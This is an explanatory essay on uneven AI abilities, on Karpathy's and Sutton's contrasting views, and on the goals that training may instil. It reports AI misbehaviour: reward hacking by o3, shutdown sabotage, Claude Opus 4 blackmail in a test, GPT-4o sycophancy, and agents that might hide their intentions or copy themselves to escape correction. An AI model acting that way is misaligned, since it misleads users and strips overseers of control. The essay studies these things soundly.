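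Programming is a better test of his account, because the usual rewards cover only part of the skill. Software can check whether a program runs more easily than whether it is readable. Karpathy finds that agents' code usually works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he was writing microGPT, a program that trains a language model in as little code as possible, he repeatedly asked a model to simplify the code further, but the model couldn't. One of his agents matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although a customer may use one address to pay and another for the account. These are one programmer's impressions, but they match what his account predicts. He also thinks laboratories could fix the problem, since a panel of language models could judge even writing.

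### How well do his examples hold up?

In 2024, models often counted two r's in "strawberry". They receive text as tokens rather than separate letters. Karpathy thinks developers have since patched this, but the patch did not cover every similar question at first. In August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which the new GPT-5 kept counting three b's in "blueberry".

His newer example is a person who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. He said that the best models answer "walk", and in Sequoia Capital's transcript he names Claude Opus 4.7. In February 2026 the software company Opper had put almost the same question to 53 models, and 42 of them said to walk. When Opper repeated the question ten times, five models said to drive every time, including Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model Karpathy named. Opper also put the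 question to 10,000 people, and more than a quarter of them chose walking. McCoy and colleagues would expect this kind of error from models, because "walk" is the most likely reply to most questions about how to travel 50 metres.

Karpathy's third example is chess, at which he said models improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because somebody at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. OpenAI researchers stated in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. But the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that one version of GPT-3.5 played at a rating of about 1750, and found the chat version of GPT-4 much less reliable. A developer's choice of data can create an isolated skill, but later training may damage it.

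### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and underrate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

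When Patel contrasted AI's skill at mathematics with its lack of continual learning, Sutton replied "Moravec's paradox" and did not elaborate. His reply extends the paradox from perception and movement to learning. That fits his view of the squirrel, because if the abilities animals share are the difficult ones, success at mathematics is little evidence of how much remains to be done.

Moravec's explanation and Karpathy's often predict the same gaps, but not always. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, yet machines became good at it once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. Walking is also ancient, but in 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues described ANYmal, a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation and then climbed a Swiss hiking trail in 31 minutes, slightly faster than the recommended time for people. A simulator can restart the robot after a fall thousands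 of times and score every attempt. Folding a shirt or gripping a ripe tomato is much harder to simulate. The supply of examples and of practice that is easy to repeat therefore seems a better guide to which abilities are hard for machines to learn than how long ago those abilities evolved.

### Do the gaps close as models improve?

An average score can hide a gap in a model's abilities, because a score of 90 per cent could mean that the model is right nine times in ten on every kind of question, or that it is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that AI errors are unusual because they are local and hard to foresee, since a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a wrong answer stated confidently.

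He cites a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more work and were 25 per cent faster. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The experiment therefore shows that this gap in GPT-4's abilities affected the consultants' results, but it doesn't measure how common such gaps were.

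More computation doesn't always improve performance. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones, longer reasoning lowered accuracy, or performance collapsed as problems became more complex. Some of these declines are temporary. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues tested a still larger model on 11 tasks where larger models had done worse, and on six of them performance fell and then rose again as model size increased.

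*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measures the overall pattern most directly. It estimates eight capabilities from AI systems' results on a battery of tests. A question may need several capabilities, so the researchers used a statistical model in which the weakest of them limits success most. The two Gemini 3 models were strongest overall, but relative strengths and weaknesses were similar across systems. Knowledge of facts and concepts, language, and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities. Planning actions and working out means to an end were among the weakest. So was object permanence, whereas newborn chicks already expect a hidden object to stay where it is.

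This suggests that a better model is better at nearly everything but no more even. However, the evidence compares different systems, and following one developer's models for several years would be a stronger test. The profile also doesn't show why abilities are uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that "jagged" is only a description until researchers know which intermediate results a task requires and whether the network computes and uses them. The team therefore built an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer adds up numbers on a board, and the upper layer combines one of those sums with the history of earlier boards to set the odds for the next board. They trained networks only on the upper layer. When a network fails at this task, they can check whether it never computed the sum or computed it but didn't use it, which is hard to check for a question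 about a car wash.

### Mathematics, housework and long jobs

Abilities have also improved at very different speeds. In July 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared several fields by time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time. Time horizons in mathematics contests had doubled about every seven weeks over nine months, while those for Tesla's driving software had doubled about every 14 months over three years. By September 2026 Epoch AI had declared even the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems saturated.

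Models started out far worse than people at using a computer but improved quickly. OSWorld tests everyday tasks in ordinary software. When it came out in 2024, the best model completed 12 per cent of the tasks and people completed 72 per cent. Anthropic reported 61 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version in September 2025. Progress in housework has been slower. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, software controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly completed tasks.

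Long jobs are difficult even in fields where models are strong, because errors accumulate. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of working an hour without a serious mistake, it will get through an eight-hour day without one 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸) and a 40-hour week 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

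These differences broadly fit Karpathy's account. Mathematical answers are easy to check, and a model can practise producing them as often as its developers like. A robot practises physical tasks more slowly, because it has to pick up whatever it drops before trying again.

### The case for lasting difference

Language models and animal minds might stay different, as planes and birds have, because different pressures keep shaping them. For example, a brain has to run on very little power, while developers can use far more. The Algorithmic Bridge therefore predicts that further training will extend a model's strongest abilities, its "spikes", more than it fills the gaps between them.

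One of the essay's main examples of a lasting gap was ARC-AGI-3, but scores on it rose from almost nothing to well above half within the next nine months. This is evidence against particular gaps being permanent. It is weaker evidence that unevenness is disappearing, because developers can work on exactly what a public test measures. Karpathy complained in his December 2025 review that benchmarks have checkable answers almost by definition, so laboratories can create similar training tasks and improve models' abilities just in those areas. Gaps that no benchmark measures may last much longer.

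### The case for convergence

Planes and birds share some features, such as curved wings, because they fly through the same air. Minds that deal with the same world might share features for a similar reason. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that networks trained in different ways represent the world more similarly as they improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

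To test it, they took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision networks and gave the captions to language models. For each item they found its k nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the items that produced the most similar internal activity. The item's score was the share of neighbours that the two networks had in common:

score = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / k

Here N₁ and N₂ are the two sets of neighbours, and k is 10. If a picture of a beach and its caption share two neighbours, the score is 0.2. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023), so the similarity is real but partial. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a true difference.

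Later tests have supported a narrower version of the idea. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matching pairs of examples, which would be very hard if the models organised meaning differently. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that similarity scores tend to rise with a network's size for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still showed similar patterns in which items were closest to each other.

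The evidence from brains is also mixed. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in 2021 and found that those better at predicting the next word were better at predicting people's brain activity as they read or listened. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that simple features, such as sentence length and word position, could account for much of the match in some of the same data. In vision, the trend may have reversed. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate image networks were worse at predicting activity in monkeys' visual cortex than earlier, less accurate ones.

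Even strong convergence between networks would be weaker evidence about animals than it seems. People took the photographs, chose the subjects and wrote the captions, so all the networks learned from what humans had chosen to record. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar abilities. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, but their brains and lives are still very different.

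Training that adds memory, a body or self-play is a more direct way to make machine abilities resemble those of animals. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is an early example with a body. The developers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to produce robot movements. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier robot model that had learned mainly from robot data. The web training helped RT-2 recognise objects and instructions, but RT-2 did not learn any movements from it that were missing from the robot data.

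### What each side has forecast

The best-known forecast is Karpathy's. In the interview with Patel, he said it would take about a decade before one would hire agents in place of an employee or an intern, and he called this an intuition from 15 years in the field. The problems he listed included continual learning, computer use and handling images and sound. People often misreport this forecast. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that he put artificial general intelligence at least a decade away.

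Andrej Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within weeks. Alberto (2026) recalls in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* that in October 2025 Karpathy called their output "slop" and said he mostly used autocomplete. By December he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code himself to leaving about 80 per cent to agents. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his example of an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier. Other programmers noticed the change too. *November Inflection* (2026) is by a developer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

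Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. According to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026), he is building a team there that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He now has a commercial interest in such agents, but he made all these remarks before he took the job. In April he still compared agents to interns who need supervision.

| Date | Forecast | What would count as success | Position in October 2026 |
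|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Silver and Sutton: experience will dwarf human data | Not defined | Too vague to score |
| September 2025 | Sutton: systems trained on experience will supersede language models | Better results on the same range of tasks | No such system yet; no deadline |
| October 2025 | Patel: language models reach general intelligence first, and their successors follow Sutton's vision | General intelligence, then successors that learn from experience | No agreed test or deadline |
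| October 2025 | Karpathy: agents need about a decade | An agent one would hire in place of an employee or intern | Well ahead in programming; open elsewhere |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: a core with a billion weights can converse productively in 20 years | A useful conversation with a model of that size | Open until 2045 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic: at least 60 per cent chance that AI research needs no people by the end of 2028 | A system that can build its own successor | Open; fairly easy to score |
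| July 2026 | Sutton: 10 per cent chance by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2040, that people understand intelligence deeply | Not defined | Has dates but no test |

If the forecast Patel made in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode after the Sutton interview came true, both sides could claim to have been right. Silver and Sutton's forecast is hard to judge because the result depends on whether one counts tokens or computation. DeepSeek-V3 Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Even if each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had run to the maximum of 65,536 tokens, they would have totalled about 350 billion tokens, or about 2 per cent as many. But xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. It is also unclear whether attempts at mathematics problems that people wrote should count as experience.

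Sutton's forecast is similarly hard to test. If a future system started from human text and then learned most of what it knew on the job, Sutton could say that experience mattered more, and Karpathy could say that the text had made that learning possible. A forecast that could settle the disagreement would need to specify a date, a set of tasks and a limit on how much human text the system may use.

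## What goals and drives would each kind of system have?

The amount of human text a system starts from would affect its goals as well as its abilities. The table shows the pressures and drives that Karpathy listed in *The space of minds*.

| Pressure on animals | Expected result | Pressure on language models | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | Self-preservation | Predicting human text | Imitating any kind of writer |
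| Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction; fear, anger, disgust | Reinforcement learning on tasks | Guessing what a task rewards |
| Life in groups | Bonding, alliances, reading other minds | Tests of which version users return to | Seeking the average user's approval |
| Balancing exploration against using what is known | Curiosity and play | Failure at a task isn't fatal | Uneven abilities |

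The two lists are separate, so entries in the same row don't correspond. Only the animal list includes self-preservation. Karpathy describes a model as starting up from fixed weights, processing tokens and then dying, and he lists no pressure that would make it avoid dying.

### How training could produce these tendencies

Imitation comes from pretraining, and Karpathy treats it as the oldest layer of a model's behaviour, to which later training adds.

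Reinforcement learning could give a model a habit of guessing what will be rewarded, because the model practises on a great many tasks whose scorers it usually can't see. When the instructions and the scoring differ, an attempt that satisfies the scorer gets more reward than one that only follows the instructions. For example, if a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it, fifteen might fail and one might alter the tests so that they pass. The formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would give the cheating attempt an advantage of about +3.9, more than twice what a correct answer gets when a quarter of attempts succeed. Models may therefore learn to cheat fastest from tasks that are very hard or faulty.

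A language model could learn to seek approval from training on people's preferences, and from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution". A version that flatters users can win such a test even if nobody at the company meant to reward flattery.

He writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user", but this is a metaphor. An animal's hunger grows until it eats and then subsides, whereas a deployed model's weights don't change when users ignore it. The lists also differ less than they seem. People seek approval too, and in 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

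### Does feedback teach flattery?

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests did not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the test results were positive. It began restoring the old version on 28 April.

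One would expect this from Karpathy's account, but he wrote his list seven months later, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the explanation more broadly. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user needed correcting. When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements from Anthropic, and about 52 per cent in another collection, with annotators from five countries. This preference was often strongest where the user was right, so human feedback seems to encourage flattery less directly than people often assume.

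Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with another language model as the judge. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when they downplayed those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

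Imitation could explain part of this apparent approval-seeking, since people who talk to each other online often share opinions. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large base models repeated a user's views about as much as models trained on human feedback did. Some of it may therefore belong under the first item on Karpathy's list.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, although one would expect a rise if users reward it. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, but people found an even more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which users rated sycophantic answers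 as better. Both results could be right if current models are already about as sycophantic as users like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest.

The ordinary chatbot also moved people's decisions away from their initial leaning, probably because its arguments contained useful information. A flattering answer can evidently still improve a decision. But comparisons between studies need caution because *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that researchers define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people to judge it.

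### Satisfying the scorer

There is clearer evidence that reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but less than 1 per cent at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might be because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed. When METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it said no all ten times. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents in a serious incident in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how an automatic scorer worked.

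Reward hacking is a problem for reinforcement learning in general, not just for ghosts. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that learned a boat-racing game by trial and error, without human text. It drove in circles collecting points, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. Agents of the kind Sutton wants would face the same problem.

### Where would self-preservation come from?

Karpathy's list for models omits self-preservation, but some tests have found behaviour that resembles it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that o3 always complied once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of finishing the problems.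 In later Palisade tests, however, some models still resisted under clear instructions, and how often depended partly on whether the prompt suggested a story about survival.

Reward could produce such behaviour without any wish to survive, because a system that has learned to finish tasks can't finish them once it is off. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind put agents in a small grid world where they could press a button to avoid being interrupted. One of the standard agents they trained, which had not learned from any text, learned to press the button because that led to more reward.

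Training on human text could also be enough to make a model resist being shut down. Many stories have machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model may continue a scene the way those stories usually do. In a test Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried in 96 per cent of runs to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It seems more likely to have learned this from thrillers than from being rewarded for programming.

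Human data and reward may also combine to shape a model's goals. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. Reward taught the model to cheat, but the other bad behaviour seems to have depended on what cheating means to people.

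A better experiment would pretrain two networks, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without stories or discussion of machines resisting shutdown. Researchers would then give a copy of each network reinforcement learning on long tasks and put all four versions through the same shutdown tests. If imitation is sufficient, both versions trained on ordinary text should resist. If reward is sufficient, both versions given reinforcement learning should resist. If resistance requires both, only the version trained on ordinary text and given reinforcement learning should resist. The researchers should also threaten shutdown after the task is finished, when it would not reduce the system's reward, because a system that resists only before then is probably protecting the task.

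Even the filtered text would still contain human self-preservation, since nobody could remove every character who fears death. Only the developers could easily run such a test at the scale of a frontier model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour.

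### Safety in the era of experience

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience would increase some safety risks. An agent that pursues a goal for months by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

They also expect safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and it could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behavior. People could use the two-level process to correct a badly chosen reward, for example before a system told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. The need for physical testing would also slow progress, because trials of a new drug, for example, take time.

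This last benefit wouldn't apply to programming or mathematics, where an agent can test its work as fast as a computer allows, and it would be weaker for Silver's company if its agents learn in simulated worlds. Noticing distress is also useful only if the agent has a reason to relieve it, which a con artist who notices a victim's unease may not have.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn by reinforcement. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes expects language models to plateau before they become truly dangerous. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton's reward scheme would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

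Byrnes begins with two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal. The agent may get rewarded for something its designers didn't want, as in the boat race. The value function it uses to judge plans may also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an alcohol addiction change their own future rewards by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An agent that changed its future rewards in a similar way would be hard to steer.

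At present, developers who see an agent misbehave can switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee the developers' intervention and work around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, and it would then be too late to correct it.

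Byrnes next considers whether the agent might be kind anyway. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others and want to follow norms. A language model gets its kindness from pretraining, which turns a record of what people said into a tendency to say it. An agent trained only on rewards has neither source. It could learn that people queue for ice cream and what happens when they do, but that knowledge would give it no reason of its own to respect the queue.

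He then applies this to Silver and Sutton's examples. If an agent's reward depends on the steps a fitness tracker records, it could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's reported satisfaction, it could pressure the user into giving good reports. Byrnes says the two-level scheme doesn't help if every reward it could choose is dangerous. Rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the ability to make long-term plans, and that ability is one of the proposal's main attractions.

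One possible reply is that a young agent would be too weak to coerce anyone. Its clumsy attempts would earn negative feedback, and it might keep the resulting habits as it grew stronger. Byrnes's point about value functions is a reason to doubt this, but doesn't prove the habits would fail. He also doesn't prove that every reward in the scheme is dangerous. He challenges its supporters to write down a reward in detail, and he thinks a safe one probably exists.

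Byrnes mostly agrees with Silver and Sutton on the narrower claim that the problem is unsolved. Their paper says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver says he doesn't want to claim they have the answers. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. That is a poor reply, because Silver and Sutton themselves try to work out in their paper how future agents will behave.

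Byrnes worried least about language models. In the comments on his post, he wrote that o3's dishonesty probably reflected a minor flaw in training that companies would soon correct without new ideas. METR's findings in 2026 suggest that he was too optimistic even about language models.

### Human vices or no human concepts

Developers can ask a language model in ordinary words to be honest or avoid harm, because it has learned from human text how people use those words. People can also read much of its reasoning. But the model has learned about flattery and blackmail from human text too, and training it on a narrow task can bring out a bad character.

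An agent trained without human data would have no examples of blackmail to copy, but it could still discover coercion if coercion increased its reward, and people couldn't use language to tell it to stop. It might also do harm without recognisable malice by following conventions of its own, as DORA did in Diplomacy.

The ghost looks safer for now, mainly because people can instruct it and examine what it writes. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. For example, o3 cheated, yet said that this was not what the user wanted. Byrnes also thinks that language models are behaving more callously as developers add more reinforcement learning. A hybrid could understand very well what people want and still prioritize satisfying the scorer.

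Byrnes is working on a reward that would make an agent care about others as most people do. He says nobody yet knows how the brain's reward system produces this concern. If he succeeded, the agent would have more in common with a social animal than a language model does, or than the agent Silver and Sutton describe would. Its designers would have to choose which animal drives to copy, since Karpathy's list of them also includes dominance and anger.

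### Sutton on succession

Sutton told Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four. The last needs more support, because the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power, though Sutton was talking about the long run.

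He thinks people should be proud of this change. In his account, the universe has passed from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now entering an age of designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects us to understand the minds we design. But his own paper warns that agents trained on experience may be harder to interpret. Engineers could fully understand the learning algorithm and still not know what an agent had learned from years of experience.

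Sutton said we can choose whether to regard such beings as our offspring or as strangers. Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand them the future. He compared developers to parents, who can't plan their children's lives but can try to give them good values. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first.

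Byrnes doesn't think Sutton wants humanity to die out. He thinks Sutton sees no options besides building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Byrnes argues that developers could instead try to build systems that care about people. He points out that working adults could take everything their pets and elderly parents have, but most don't want to. Sutton's four reasons, even if they are all correct, are about who will hold power and don't address how the powerful will treat everyone else.

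Sutton agreed with Patel that people should try to make the future good, and he said any change should be voluntary. He didn't explain how people could refuse a change he considers inevitable.
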